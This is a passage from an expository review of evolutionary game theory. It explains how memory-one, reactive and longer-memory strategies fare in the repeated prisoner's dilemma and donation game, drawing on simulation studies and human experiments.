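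They add that such stepping-stone invasions are always possible unless players sometimes make mistakes. Mistakes cause strategies that would otherwise always cooperate with each other to behave differently. Win-stay lose-shift then defects against an unconditional cooperator about half the time. In the running example, the cooperator's average falls to about 0.25 when mistakes are rare, while win-stay lose-shift players earn nearly 1 from each other, so unconditional cooperators can no longer drift in. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, is no longer a best reply to itself when players make mistakes, because two tit-for-tat players average only 0.5, while an unconditional cooperator earns nearly 1 against tit-for-tat.

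## How do populations of memory-one players evolve?

Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium at any cost below the benefit, but a population must first evolve a strategy that supports it and then keep it. How well it does so depends on which mutant strategies arise, how often they arise and how many players there are. Theorists have mostly studied two extremes: mutants that barely differ from their parents, and mutants whose four probabilities can take any values.

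### Small mutations

In adaptive dynamics, each probability in the residents' list p changes at a rate set by the long-run payoff π(p′, p) that a nearly identical mutant p′ earns against them:

dp_i/dt = ∂π(p′, p)/∂p′_i, evaluated at p′ = p.

Suppose that k = 0.5, that everyone plays the reactive strategy (0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3), and that mutants are also reactive. A mutant who cooperates at rate γ earns 0.45 + 0.4γ, so cooperating slightly more increases the mutant's payoff. Residents cooperate in 75% of rounds, so a mutant responds to cooperation three times as often as to defection. Therefore p1 rises three times as fast as p2, at a rate of 0.47 compared with 0.16. If everyone plays (0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3) instead, a mutant earns 0.45 − 0.2γ, and both probabilities fall. A reactive population becomes more cooperative exactly when p1 − p2 is greater than c/b, and its cooperation rate never switches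 between rising and falling.

Evolution is less orderly when all memory-one strategies are allowed. LaPorte and colleagues calculated the direction of evolution from 6,561 strategies, using nine evenly spaced values for each probability and c/b = 0.1 (k = 1/9). The cooperation rate was rising at 1,876 of these points and falling at 4,677. It can also both rise and fall as a single population evolves. A population that starts at (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0) has no cooperation at first, becomes more cooperative, then less, and finally reaches full cooperation. In a population that starts at (0.6667, 0.75, 0.75, 0), the cooperation rate oscillates and settles at an intermediate level.

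Both of these lists are counting strategies, with p2 = p3, and a population of counting strategies always keeps that property. If a mutant raises p2 slightly and lowers p3 by the same amount, its extra cooperation after CD exactly offsets its missing cooperation after DC, because CD and DC are equally common in such a population and the resident is equally likely to cooperate after either. The long-run shares of the four outcomes therefore stay the same, and so does the mutant's payoff. Since separating p2 and p3 brings no gain, they change at the same rate. This argument doesn't use the payoffs of the particular game, so it holds in every symmetric game with two moves.

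Populations that start elsewhere need not approach the counting strategies. In the donation game, the gap between p2 and p3 shrinks only while p1 + p4 is greater than p2 + p3. When the sums are equal, which is the condition for a zero-determinant strategy, the gap momentarily stays the same.

### Where the paths end

The population stops moving at an equalizer, because every mutant earns the same against it. LaPorte and colleagues prove that there are no other resting places in the interior of the cube. On the normalised scale, the rest points satisfy

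(1 + k)(p1 − p2) = k(1 − p1 + p3) and p1 + p4 = p2 + p3.

These two equations describe a two-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional cube. Eight of the 6,561 grid points lie on it, from (0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8).

LaPorte and colleagues then followed the path from every grid point until it came to rest or hit the boundary of the cube. They repeated the exercise for the 729 counting strategies on the grid, this time allowing only mutants that are counting strategies too:

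| End of the path | All memory-one strategies | Counting strategies only |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation (p1 = 1) | 1,835 (28%) | 190 (26%) |
| Full defection (p4 = 0) | 1,375 (21%) | 140 (19%) |
| Elsewhere on the boundary | 2,964 (45%) | 229 (31%) |
| An equalizer | 387 (6%) | 170 (23%) |

Fewer than three in ten paths reach full cooperation, even though the cost of cooperating is only a tenth of the benefit. A path that reaches full cooperation or full defection does end there, because nothing pushes the other three probabilities to change. The largest group, the paths that reach the boundary elsewhere, is the hardest to interpret, because the calculation stops at the boundary even though a population could keep moving along the edge of the cube.

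### Stable against neighbours

A cooperative population can resist every small mutation and still lose to a very different strategy. Take the strategy (1, 0, 0, 1/2), which cooperates half the time after mutual defection, and let k = 3. A mutant with p1 = 0.99 occasionally defects during mutual cooperation and gains 3. Both players then defect, and the mutant loses 5 on average before mutual cooperation returns. Small mutations therefore lower the mutant's payoff. But a player who always defects exploits the residents in one round out of three and earns 4/3 per round on average, while residents earn 1 from each other.

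The same calculation for other values of p4 gives the highest k at which the strategy (1, 0, 0, p4) is stable:

| p4 | Against small mutations | Against every strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (win-stay lose-shift) | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 19 | 4 |
| 1/10 | 109 | 10 |

Generous tit-for-tat has no such gap. Payoffs against a reactive player are linear in the opponent's cooperation rate, so a large reduction in cooperation raises the opponent's payoff only if a small one does. LaPorte and colleagues conclude that more strategies can maintain cooperation if offspring resemble their parents. These additional strategies are protected only while no mutant plays a very different strategy.

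### Paths in reverse

The donation game has a time-reversal symmetry. Running any path of an evolving population backwards and replacing (p1, p2, p3, p4) with (1 − p4, 1 − p3, 1 − p2, 1 − p1) gives another possible path. This symmetry pairs strategies that attract a population with strategies that repel one.

The generous strategy (1, 0.4, 1, 0.4), for example, becomes the extortionate strategy (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0). In general, a zero-determinant strategy with slope χ and baseline ℓ becomes one with the same slope and baseline 1 − ℓ on the normalised scale. At k = 0.5, the generous strategy in this example is stable against small mutations, so its extortionate counterpart must be unstable. A population of extortioners can start to cooperate in small steps, because each earns more by cooperating more with the others.

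The symmetry pairs each path that ends at full cooperation with a reversed path that starts at full defection. Full cooperation and full defection therefore need not be equally likely destinations, and the counts of 1,835 and 1,375 can differ.

Equal gains from switching are essential here. In the normalised notation S = u and T = 1 + v, reversing time and exchanging the names of the moves turns the game (u, v) into the game (−v, −u). A donation game has u = −v, so it is unchanged. Axelrod's tournament game, (−0.5, 1), becomes (−1, 0.5), a different prisoner's dilemma, so its reversed paths are paths of that game instead.

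Balabanova and colleagues prove that the symmetry also holds for strategies that remember any number of rounds. They also split payoffs into a part that stays the same when the two players swap places and a part that changes sign. For the normalised donation game, a split of this kind is

π1 = (γ1 + γ2)/2 + (1 + 2k)(γ2 − γ1)/2.

The first term is half of what the pair earns together, and the second is half of player 1's lead. As k grows, the second term dominates. Balabanova and colleagues show that tit-for-tat is always a rest point if only the second term counts. This makes sense because, in the long run, no opponent can get ahead of tit-for-tat or fall behind it.

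### Generosity against extortion

In a finite population with rare mutations, each new mutant either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. A mutant with the same payoffs as everyone else takes over a population of N players with probability 1/N. Selection favours a mutant that takes over with a probability higher than 1/N.

Stewart and Plotkin used this approach to study competition among zero-determinant strategies. Their central result is easy to see with the two strategies just mentioned. At k = 0.5 they earn:

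| | Against (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) | Against (1, 0.4, 1, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate: (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Generous: (1, 0.4, 1, 0.4) | 0.25 | 1 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner earns three times as much. But against either opponent, the generous strategy earns more than extortion would, so a single generous mutant has an advantage among extortioners and keeps it as generosity spreads.

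Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players with b = 3 and c = 1. The selection strength was 1, which is equivalent to 2 when payoffs are normalised to b − c = 1. Each population began with an extortionate strategy. Mutants were other zero-determinant strategies, with a baseline close to the resident's but a newly drawn slope. On average, the baseline rose from P, the value for extortionate strategies, to R, the value for generous ones.

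Players can also be too generous. When selection is weak and the population large, a resident strategy Y withstands a mutant X if

π(X, X) + 2π(X, Y) ≤ π(Y, X) + 2π(Y, Y).

Suppose that X cooperates fully with its own kind but earns d less than 1 against Y. If Y is generous with slope χ, then Y earns χd less than 1 against X. The condition becomes χd ≤ 2d, so Y is safe from replacement by X only if its slope is at most 2. The exact limit for a population of N players is (2N − 1)/(N + 1), or 1.97 when N = 100. The strategy (1, 0.4, 1, 0.4) can displace extortion, but it is not safe from replacement because its slope is 3.

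Stewart and Plotkin also let mutants have any four probabilities. Except when very small, the simulated populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. But these strategies occupy a tiny part of the cube of possible strategies, so this may still not be a large share of the time. Strategies close to win-stay lose-shift also did well. In a later comparison that Nowak cites, Stewart and Plotkin found that small mutations make more outcomes robust but mutual cooperation harder to evolve.

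### Does more memory or more chance help?

Baek and colleagues compared reactive and memory-one strategies, each with and without deliberate randomising. Their populations had 100 players, mutations were rare, and players carried out the wrong move 1% of the time.

Among the four reactive strategies that never randomise, cooperation kept collapsing. A tit-for-tat mutant took over a population of defectors with probability 0.013, slightly above the neutral 0.01. Unconditional cooperators then displaced tit-for-tat, because they don't fall into long runs of retaliation after a mistake, and defectors displaced the cooperators. In one set of simulations with w = 0.1, everyone defected 61.9% of the time.

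Players who can randomise can play generous tit-for-tat, which raised cooperation among reactive players when the cost of cooperating was low. When the cost was high, randomising slightly lowered cooperation because tit-for-tat mutants, which can invade a population of defectors, appeared less often.

Memory-one players did better on the whole, thanks to win-stay lose-shift. Among the 16 strategies that never randomise, win-stay lose-shift was the most common at low cost, with a share of 26.0% compared with 10.9% for always defect. At a higher cost, its share fell to 7.8% and that of always defect rose to 26.6%. The order reversed near c/b = 1/2, where win-stay lose-shift stops being an equilibrium. With strong selection and a low cost, the share of win-stay lose-shift approached 100%.

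Allowing memory-one players to randomise reduced cooperation when the cost of cooperating, c, was low. Many mutants were then imperfect copies of win-stay lose-shift that recovered from mistakes more slowly than the original strategy or were easier to exploit.

At intermediate costs, weak selection most favoured the strategy (0, 1, 0, 0), which cooperates only after being exploited. Two players who use it average a quarter of the payoff for mutual cooperation. An unconditional defector among them exploits them in a third of all rounds and earns more, but a random mutant is almost never an exact unconditional defector. Against nearly every other mutant, (0, 1, 0, 0) behaves like always defect, so it can last a long time.

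This case shows that results can depend heavily on how a simulation generates mutants. Baek and colleagues tested this by drawing the mutants' probabilities mostly from near 0 and 1 instead of evenly. This change alone made little difference, but when they also cut the error rate from 1% to 0.01%, cooperation rose sharply at intermediate costs.

The strategy (1, 0, 0, 0.1) helps to explain why both changes matter. It can support cooperation up to k = 10 but recovers slowly from mistakes. Two players who use it cooperate in only 39% of rounds with a 1% error rate, but in 98% with a 0.01% error rate. When cooperation is costly, only strategies that rarely forgive can sustain it, and they work well only if mistakes are rare.

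### Why frequent mutations can sustain cooperation

In the simulations with rare mutations and mutants drawn uniformly at random, little cooperation evolved when the benefit was less than twice the cost. Cooperative equilibria exist in these games too, and Tkadlec and colleagues attributed the low cooperation to the rarity of mutations.

They explained it with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate and generous tit-for-tat with forgiveness x = 0.1. The population has 100 players, b = 1, c = 0.7 and β = 10, which is 3 in units of b − c. Let Δ_j be the residents' average payoff minus the mutants' when there are j mutants. If one player at a time revises their strategy, a single mutant takes over with probability

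1/(1 + e^(βΔ_1) + e^(β(Δ_1 + Δ_2)) + … + e^(β(Δ_1 + … + Δ_(N−1)))).

If every Δ_j is zero, this equals 1/N. Applying the formula to the three strategies gives:

| Mutant | Residents | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat | Always defect | About 1 in 225,000 |
| Always defect | Generous tit-for-tat | About 1 in 10^32 |
| Always cooperate | Generous tit-for-tat | 1 in 100 |
| Always defect | Always cooperate | 99.9% |

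Defectors almost never take over a population of generous tit-for-tat players directly. They take over after neutral drift has replaced those players with unconditional cooperators. This drift takes about 100 mutant cooperators, whereas escaping from defection takes 225,000 generous mutants, so the population defects almost all the time. Larger populations cooperate even less, because the chance of escaping defection shrinks exponentially with the population size N, while the chance of drifting into unconditional cooperation shrinks only as 1/N. Tkadlec and colleagues prove that the cooperation rate approaches zero as N grows.

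More frequent mutations change both steps. Generous players earn less than defectors until there are about 27 of them, and a steady supply of mutants makes it easier to reach that number. Mutations also keep a few defectors around once cooperation is established. Unconditional cooperators lose more to each defector than generous players do, so the two no longer earn the same. If 1% of the population defects, generous players earn 0.0063 more per round, a small difference that still outweighs chance in a population of 100 with β = 10.

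In this three-strategy model, the cooperation rate is about 0.9 when between 2.5% and 6% of revisions are mutations, and close to zero when fewer than 0.4% are. Tkadlec and colleagues attributed the collapse to drift towards unconditional cooperation, and confirmed this by replacing always cooperate with a second copy of always defect. Cooperation then survived even when mutations were very rare, although more of the mutants were defectors.

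The pattern persisted with all reactive or all memory-one strategies allowed. If every revision is a random mutation, reactive players cooperate half the time. As mutations become less frequent, cooperation first falls towards zero, because unconditional defection does best among random opponents. It then jumps to a high level before declining again. With 100 players, cooperation was highest at mutation rates of 1% to 3% for reactive strategies and 3% to 5% for memory-one strategies. At these rates, players cooperated substantially when the cost was more than half the benefit.

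Cooperation rose in much the same way, though usually by less, when players sometimes used a random strategy in a game without adopting it permanently. Mutation rates of a few percent may be realistic. Tkadlec and colleagues cite experiments in which people try new strategies far more often than the rare-mutation models assume.

### Large populations

Tkadlec and colleagues let every player meet every other, which limited them to populations of 100 or 200. Nowak had each player choose a single partner per generation, so computing time grew only in proportion to the number of players, and populations of up to 100,000 were possible. Letting each player choose up to 100 partners made no visible difference.

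Nowak also drew mutants differently. In most of the simulations, each of the four probabilities has a one-third chance of being 0.0001, a one-third chance of being 0.9999, and a one-third chance of being drawn uniformly between those values. One mutant in 81 is therefore tit-for-tat, apart from rare mistakes. If all four probabilities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, only one mutant in 100 million would be within 0.01 of tit-for-tat in every entry. Mutants close to tit-for-tat matter because they can invade a population of defectors.

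With these changes, memory-one populations cooperated at much higher costs. In one set of simulations, Nowak fixed b = 1 and raised c from 0.95 to 0.998. The three settings were 1,000 players with a mutation rate of 1% and β = 100, and 10,000 players with a mutation rate of 0.1% and β = 10 or β = 100. Each setting had 30 runs of 10 million generations. At c = 0.95 and c = 0.99, cooperation was nearly complete in all three. It remained high up to c = 0.997, although individual runs varied more and the larger populations cooperated more. At c = 0.998 it fell almost to zero, and only the setting with 10,000 players and β = 100 kept some unstable cooperation.

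To study the effect of population size, Nowak measured how long cooperation and defection last at c = 0.95 and β = 10. When mutations are rare, a spell of defection lasts around 100,000 generations. At a mutation rate of about 0.5%, this falls to a few hundred because tit-for-tat mutants appear sooner. With 100 players, mutations only shorten spells of cooperation, but with 1,000 players, a mutation rate of about 0.03% lengthens them to some 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times as long as when mutations are very rare.

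Cooperation usually ends because players gradually become too forgiving. In these games, generous tit-for-tat can overlook at most 5% of defections at c/b = 0.95, 1% at 0.99 and 0.3% at 0.997, so small random changes in strategy can cross the limit. According to Nowak, the mutations that keep strategies varied slow this drift in a large population but disrupt cooperation in a small one.

The population size needed for cooperation is less clear. Nowak reports that at c = 0.99 cooperation fails entirely below about 2,500 players, then rises with population size and reaches about 0.91 with 100,000. But in the simulations that varied the cost, 1,000 players cooperated almost fully at c = 0.99, with a mutation rate of 1% and β = 100. The minimum of 2,500 must therefore depend on the other settings.

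At c = 0.95 and c = 0.99, cooperation was highest when the selection strength β was roughly between 100 and 1,000. With stronger selection, players almost never copied anyone who earned less, so populations got stuck in defection.

### Why the results differ

The simulations used different payoff units, so their stated selection intensities are not directly comparable:

| Simulations | Payoffs | Stated intensity | In units of b − c | Players | Mutations |
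|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart and Plotkin | b = 3, c = 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 | Rare |
| Baek and colleagues | b = 1, with c added to each payoff | w = 0.1 or 10 | 0.83 for w = 10 at c = 0.5 | 100 | Rare; drawn evenly or from near 0 and 1 |
| Tkadlec and colleagues | b = 1 | β = 10 | 5 at c = 0.5; 0.5 at c = 0.95 | 100 or 200 | From rare to constant; drawn evenly |
| Nowak, high costs | b = 1 | β = 10 or 100 | 0.1 or 1 at c = 0.99 | 1,000 or 10,000 | 0.1% or 1%; often near 0 and 1 |
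| Nowak, grid of games | b − c = 1 | β = 10 | 10 | 100 or 1,000 | 0.01% or 1%; often near 0 and 1 |

The figure for Baek and colleagues is only a rough guide, since w affects the number of offspring and β affects copying.

Stronger selection does not explain why Nowak found cooperation at such high costs. At c = 0.95 and β = 10, the selection intensity in units of b − c is 0.5, the same as in Tkadlec and colleagues' work. Even so, Nowak's populations of 500 and 1,000 players cooperated most of the time over a wide range of mutation rates.

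When Nowak drew all four probabilities uniformly, many games ended with low payoffs even with 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%. Allowing memory-one players only the two extreme values also failed, because this rules out generous tit-for-tat, which needs a small but positive chance of forgiving. A mixture of extreme and intermediate probabilities gave the best results. Noise also limits cooperation. If every probability has to lie between 0.01 and 0.99, p1 − p2 can't exceed 0.98, and no reactive strategy can make cooperation worthwhile when c/b is above that. With Nowak's limits of 0.0001 and 0.9999, the ceiling is 0.9998.

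The collapse between c = 0.997 and c = 0.998 is therefore not an equilibrium threshold. It also does not isolate the effect of cost, because the intensity in units of b − c also falls by a third between the two games. On Nowak's grid of games, where that intensity stays at 10, populations of 1,000 memory-one players with a mutation rate of 1% reached full cooperation in every donation game from k = 1 to k = 8.

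## Is anything lost by remembering only one round?

If Ann uses a fixed memory-one strategy, Ben gains nothing by remembering more than the last round. Whatever strategy he uses, he could replace it with some memory-one strategy without changing either player's long-run payoff. Longer memory can still matter when both players have it, or when a player meets several opponents.

### Press and Dyson's argument

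Suppose Ann uses the list p and Ben's strategy depends on the whole history. We can group the weeks of a long game by the outcome of the week before. Ben's probability of cooperating after CC may vary from week to week, depending on older events. We write q̄1 for its average over all the weeks that follow CC. His averages for the other three outcomes, with his own move written first, complete the list q̄ = (q̄1, q̄2, q̄3, q̄4).

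Ann ignores the older events. After CC she cooperates with probability p1 every time, independently of what Ben does that week. The share of weeks in which both cooperate after a week of CC is therefore v_CC × p1 × q̄1. Ben's probability varies between these weeks, but Ann's does not, so only Ben's average matters. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of successive outcomes, so the long-run shares satisfy

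v = vM,

where M is the transition matrix for the lists p and q̄. This is the equation for a game between two memory-one players. If it has only one solution, Ben could switch to q̄ without changing the shares of the four outcomes or either player's payoff. Press and Dyson compare his use of older history to a random number generator, since that is all it amounts to from Ann's side. The argument also works for games that may end, if the averages weight each round as the payoffs do.

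Tit-for-two-tats shows how the replacement works. Suppose Ann plays tit-for-tat but makes a mistake 10% of the time, so her list is (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1). Ben plays tit-for-two-tats without mistakes. In the long run, 104 weeks divide up as follows:

| Last week | Number of weeks | Ben drives the week after | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both drove | 91 | 91 | 1 |
| Only Ben drove | 11 | 10 | 10/11 |
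| Only Ann drove | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither drove | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the 11 weeks when only Ben drove, Ann had also stayed at home the week before, so Ben retaliated. The replacement is therefore (1, 10/11, 1, 0). Whichever strategy Ben uses, Ann drives in 92 of the 104 weeks and Ben in 102. At k = 0.5, Ann averages 1.03 and Ben 0.84.

The replacement depends on how Ann plays. If her error rate is ε, its second entry is 1/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 at an error rate of 1% and 2/3 if she tosses a coin every week. Ben can't work out the replacement from his own rule alone. As Press and Dyson note, he has to play or simulate the game long enough to measure the averages.

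A memory-one replacement calculated for one opponent can give the wrong payoffs against another. If Ann drives every other week, she never misses two trips in a row, so tit-for-two-tats always cooperates and she averages 1.25. Against the replacement, (1, 10/11, 1, 0), she would average 1.18.

The argument makes best replies easier to find, because only memory-one opponents need to be checked against a memory-one strategy. Glynatsi and colleagues prove a similar result for reactive-n strategies, which respond to the other player's last n moves. If Ann uses one, Ben has a best reply that depends only on his own last n moves and never randomises. That leaves 16 candidates for n = 2 and at most 256 for n = 3.

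### When both players remember more

If Ann also remembers older rounds, her probability of cooperating after CC is no longer the same every time. Her moves and Ben's can then be correlated, in which case multiplying their average probabilities gives the wrong probability for their pair of moves.

The all-or-none strategies studied in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) are a good example. An all-or-none player with n rounds of memory cooperates only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last n rounds. For n = 1, this is win-stay lose-shift.

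Suppose Ann and Ben both use the version with n = 2 and Ben misses a trip by mistake. Both stay at home for the next two weeks, and then both drive again. Each stays at home after the first week of DD and drives after the second, so each drives after half of the DD weeks. Replacing the rule with the average frequency of driving after each outcome gives the memory-one strategy (1, 0, 0, 1/2).

The two strategies earn the same against an unconditional defector, since both cooperate in one week out of three, but they earn different amounts when each plays against itself. After DD, two players who use (1, 0, 0, 1/2) each toss their own coin, and if only one of them drives, both stay at home the week after. So they need seven weeks on average to recover from a mistake, as found earlier, while the all-or-none pair needs three. With a 1% error rate, the memory-one pair cooperates in 90% of rounds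 and the all-or-none pair in 95%.

As a successful strategy spreads through a population, it meets copies of itself more often. Stewart and Plotkin point out that a mutant's payoff against its own kind may depend on how much it remembers, even if its payoff against memory-one residents does not. Their results on robust generous strategies still hold against mutants with longer memories. The proof only requires that two mutants earn no more than R each, and when 2R > T + S their average cannot exceed R, however much they remember.

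Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, found that optimised strategies with longer memory can also outperform memory-one strategies when a player meets several different opponents. This is probably because the best memory-one reply differs between opponents, and a player who remembers more can use earlier rounds to work out which kind of opponent they are facing.

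### Cooperation at higher costs

A player who remembers n rounds needs a probability for each of 4^n possible histories, or 2^n if only the other player's moves count:

| Rounds remembered | Probabilities | Strategies that never randomise | Probabilities, reactive only | Reactive strategies that never randomise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | About 1.8 × 10^19 | 8 | 256 |

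Since nobody can search the larger strategy spaces completely, Hilbe and colleagues started from three requirements. Players should keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, return to it within n + 1 rounds of a mistake, and defect for at least n rounds after being exploited. The all-or-none strategy with n rounds of memory meets all three, and any other strategy that meets them behaves the same way when mistakes are rare.

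Mutual cooperation between all-or-none players is an equilibrium if b/c ≥ (n + 1)/n. On the normalised scale, this becomes

k ≤ n.

A player who defects once gains k and then loses 1 in each of n rounds of mutual defection, so the player has a net gain only if k > n. For n = 1, this is the limit found earlier for win-stay lose-shift.

Some memory-one strategies can tolerate the same costs. The strategy (1, 0, 0, 1/n) is also stable up to k = n, and so is generous tit-for-tat if it forgives with probability 1/(n + 1). They differ in how many rounds two players need, on average, to recover from a mistake:

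| Highest k | All-or-none, n = k | (1, 0, 0, 1/n) | Generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 23 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 119 | 11 |

Generous tit-for-tat does as well as all-or-none by this measure and needs no extra memory. But, as Hilbe and colleagues note, it is vulnerable to the drift towards unconditional cooperation described earlier. All-or-none players prevent this drift by exploiting unconditional cooperators. With n = 2, an all-or-none player who has started to exploit an unconditional cooperator stops only after mistakes in two consecutive rounds, so when mistakes are rare the exploitation lasts for most of the game.

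Hilbe and colleagues also tested all 65,536 strategies that remember two rounds and never randomise, with an error rate of 1%. For b/c between 1 and 10, they found 11 cooperative equilibria in which every alternative earned strictly less:

| Behaviour | Number of strategies | Minimum b/c | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-none with two rounds of memory | 4 | 1.53 | 95% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 4 | 2.04 | 97% |
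| Win-stay lose-shift with a one-round delay | 3 | 2.02 to 2.08 | 95% to 97% |

Longer retaliation supports cooperation at higher costs, but each mistake then reduces the players' payoffs by more. There were also 15 equilibria of mutual defection and eight in which the players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

In simulations of evolving populations, cooperation rose sharply once b/c exceeded 1.5 when players remembered two rounds, but became substantial only once b/c exceeded 2 when they remembered one. The advantage of the longer memory nearly disappeared when players remembered how often each of them had cooperated but not in which rounds. Remembering which rounds helps players resume cooperation at the same time, as it does for the all-or-none pair.

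*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search for friendly rivals among strategies that remember three rounds and never randomise. A friendly rival is both a partner and competitive. Only a tiny fraction of the strategies qualify, but they are robust in populations of any size and at any benefit-to-cost ratio.

### Partners that react to older moves

For reactive-2 strategies, let x_CD be the probability that Ann cooperates if Ben cooperated two weeks ago and defected last week. Both letters refer to Ben's moves, with the older one first. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that such a strategy is a partner exactly when

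x_CC = 1, (x_CD + x_DC)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b) and x_DD ≤ 1 − c/b.

The second condition comes from an opponent who alternates between C and D. Suppose that Ben does this with b = 3 and c = 1. Over two weeks he pays 1 once and receives 3(x_CD + x_DC) on average. Mutual cooperation would earn him 4, so alternating does not pay if

3(x_CD + x_DC) − 1 ≤ 4.

The two probabilities must therefore average no more than 5/6. For tit-for-two-tats both are 1, so Ben earns 5 every two weeks, or 2.5 a week instead of 2. The limit is below 1 whenever c is positive, so tit-for-two-tats is not a partner in any donation game.

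Ann can forgive single defections more cautiously, for example by setting both probabilities to 5/6. She can also use 2/3 after a defection last week and 1 after a defection two weeks ago, as generous tit-for-tat does at its limit. In either case x_DD can be at most 2/3.

With three rounds of memory, the strategy also has to withstand opponents who repeat CCD, CDD or CCDD. The conditions are simpler if Ann only counts Ben's defections in the last n rounds. After j defections, she may cooperate with probability at most

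1 − (j/n)(c/b).

With n = 10 and c/b = 1/3, each remembered defection lowers the limit by 1/30. The result holds against every opponent, including those who remember more than n rounds.

Tit-for-tat is already a partner at any cost below the benefit, but longer memory makes partners more common relative to defectors. Glynatsi and colleagues compared the share of the strategy space occupied by partners with the share occupied by strategies that lead to stable mutual defection, and found that the ratio of partners to defectors rises with the memory length n. With longer memory, random mutations should therefore produce near-partners more often relative to near-defectors.

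In the simulations, the strategies that evolved punished a defection in the last round more than one from two rounds ago, although the timing makes no difference in the conditions for being a partner. This happened because random mutants never have x_CC exactly equal to 1, and among such imperfect partners, those that punish without delay last longer.

*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds that longer memory becomes more effective as another round becomes more likely, because short games provide little history to use.

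### When more options hurt

Being able to use more of the last round can be a disadvantage for players who are still learning. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, simulated pairs in which one player could use any memory-one strategy and the other only reactive ones. At each step, one of the players tried a random strategy from their own set and usually kept it if it earned more. With b = 1 and β = 100, the first-named player's average payoffs over a billion steps were:

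| Cost c | Memory-one against memory-one | Memory-one against reactive | Reactive against memory-one | Reactive against reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.664 | 0.559 | 0.566 | 0.538 |
| 0.3 | 0.322 | 0.248 | 0.288 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.091 | 0.142 | 0.114 |

The reactive player earned more than the memory-one player at every cost, but two memory-one players earned more than two reactive players. If players could choose in advance which set of strategies to use, memory-one would be the better choice at c = 0.1 whatever the other player chose. At c = 0.3, each player would do best to match the other. At c = 0.5, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player earns more by choosing reactive strategies whatever the other does, but both earn more if both choose memory-one than if both choose reactive.

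Schmid and colleagues explain that players with fewer strategies to choose from discover more quickly how to defect, which helps them when cooperation is costly. This doesn't contradict Press and Dyson, who assume that the memory-one player's strategy stays fixed.

### How much do people remember?

Experimental results are mixed. Baek and colleagues cite some studies in which simple rules based on the last round describe most people's strategies well, and others in which the average rate of past cooperation matters.

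*Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) reviews experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the length of the game is uncertain, the most common strategies appear to be always defect, grim, and tit-for-tat and its variants. Studies that allow for longer memory find either that it is unnecessary or that people prefer a more lenient form of tit-for-tat. People rarely seem to use win-stay lose-shift, although it often does well in simulations. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that partners may find it hard to understand how this strategy returns to cooperation through a round of mutual defection.

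Games without mistakes are a poor test of memory, because if two people cooperate in every round, their moves fit tit-for-tat, grim, tit-for-two-tats and unconditional cooperation equally well. Some experimenters therefore add noise by occasionally reversing a player's choice. Longer-memory and more lenient strategies then become more common. In one such experiment, by Fudenberg and colleagues, players said they tended to treat a first defection as an error and defected only after several.

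When people know how long the game will last, they also respond to the round number, and four fixed probabilities cannot represent that response. In games of more than a few rounds, they typically cooperate until three or four rounds before the end. Even after 20 days of playing ten-round games with changing partners, participants in one study cooperated at high rates until round eight.

Remembering takes effort. Schmid and colleagues cite experiments in which players had to memorise something else during the game. These players used simpler strategies and did worse.

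Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, ran much longer games in a Brussels laboratory. Participants played 100 rounds without knowing when the game would end, either with the same partner throughout or with a new one each round. Each payoff was 1 higher than in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection were the most common outcomes with fixed partners, while mutual defection was the most common with changing partners. Participants were mostly learning the game in the first 25 rounds, so shorter experiments may provide little evidence of the strategies people settle on.

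Montero-Porras and colleagues grouped participants by behaviour and fitted memory-one strategies to each group. Among participants with fixed partners, they found behaviour resembling always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. But the experiment cannot show whether people used only one round of memory, because the screen reminded them only of the last round and the researchers looked only for memory-one strategies.

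They made this restriction partly because they took Press and Dyson's result to mean that longer-memory strategies would be difficult to tell apart from memory-one strategies. However, equal payoffs do not imply identical sequences of moves. In the earlier example, fitting four probabilities to Ben's moves would suggest that he forgives at random in 10 cases out of 11. Sorting the same weeks by what Ann did the week before would show that his moves are not random.
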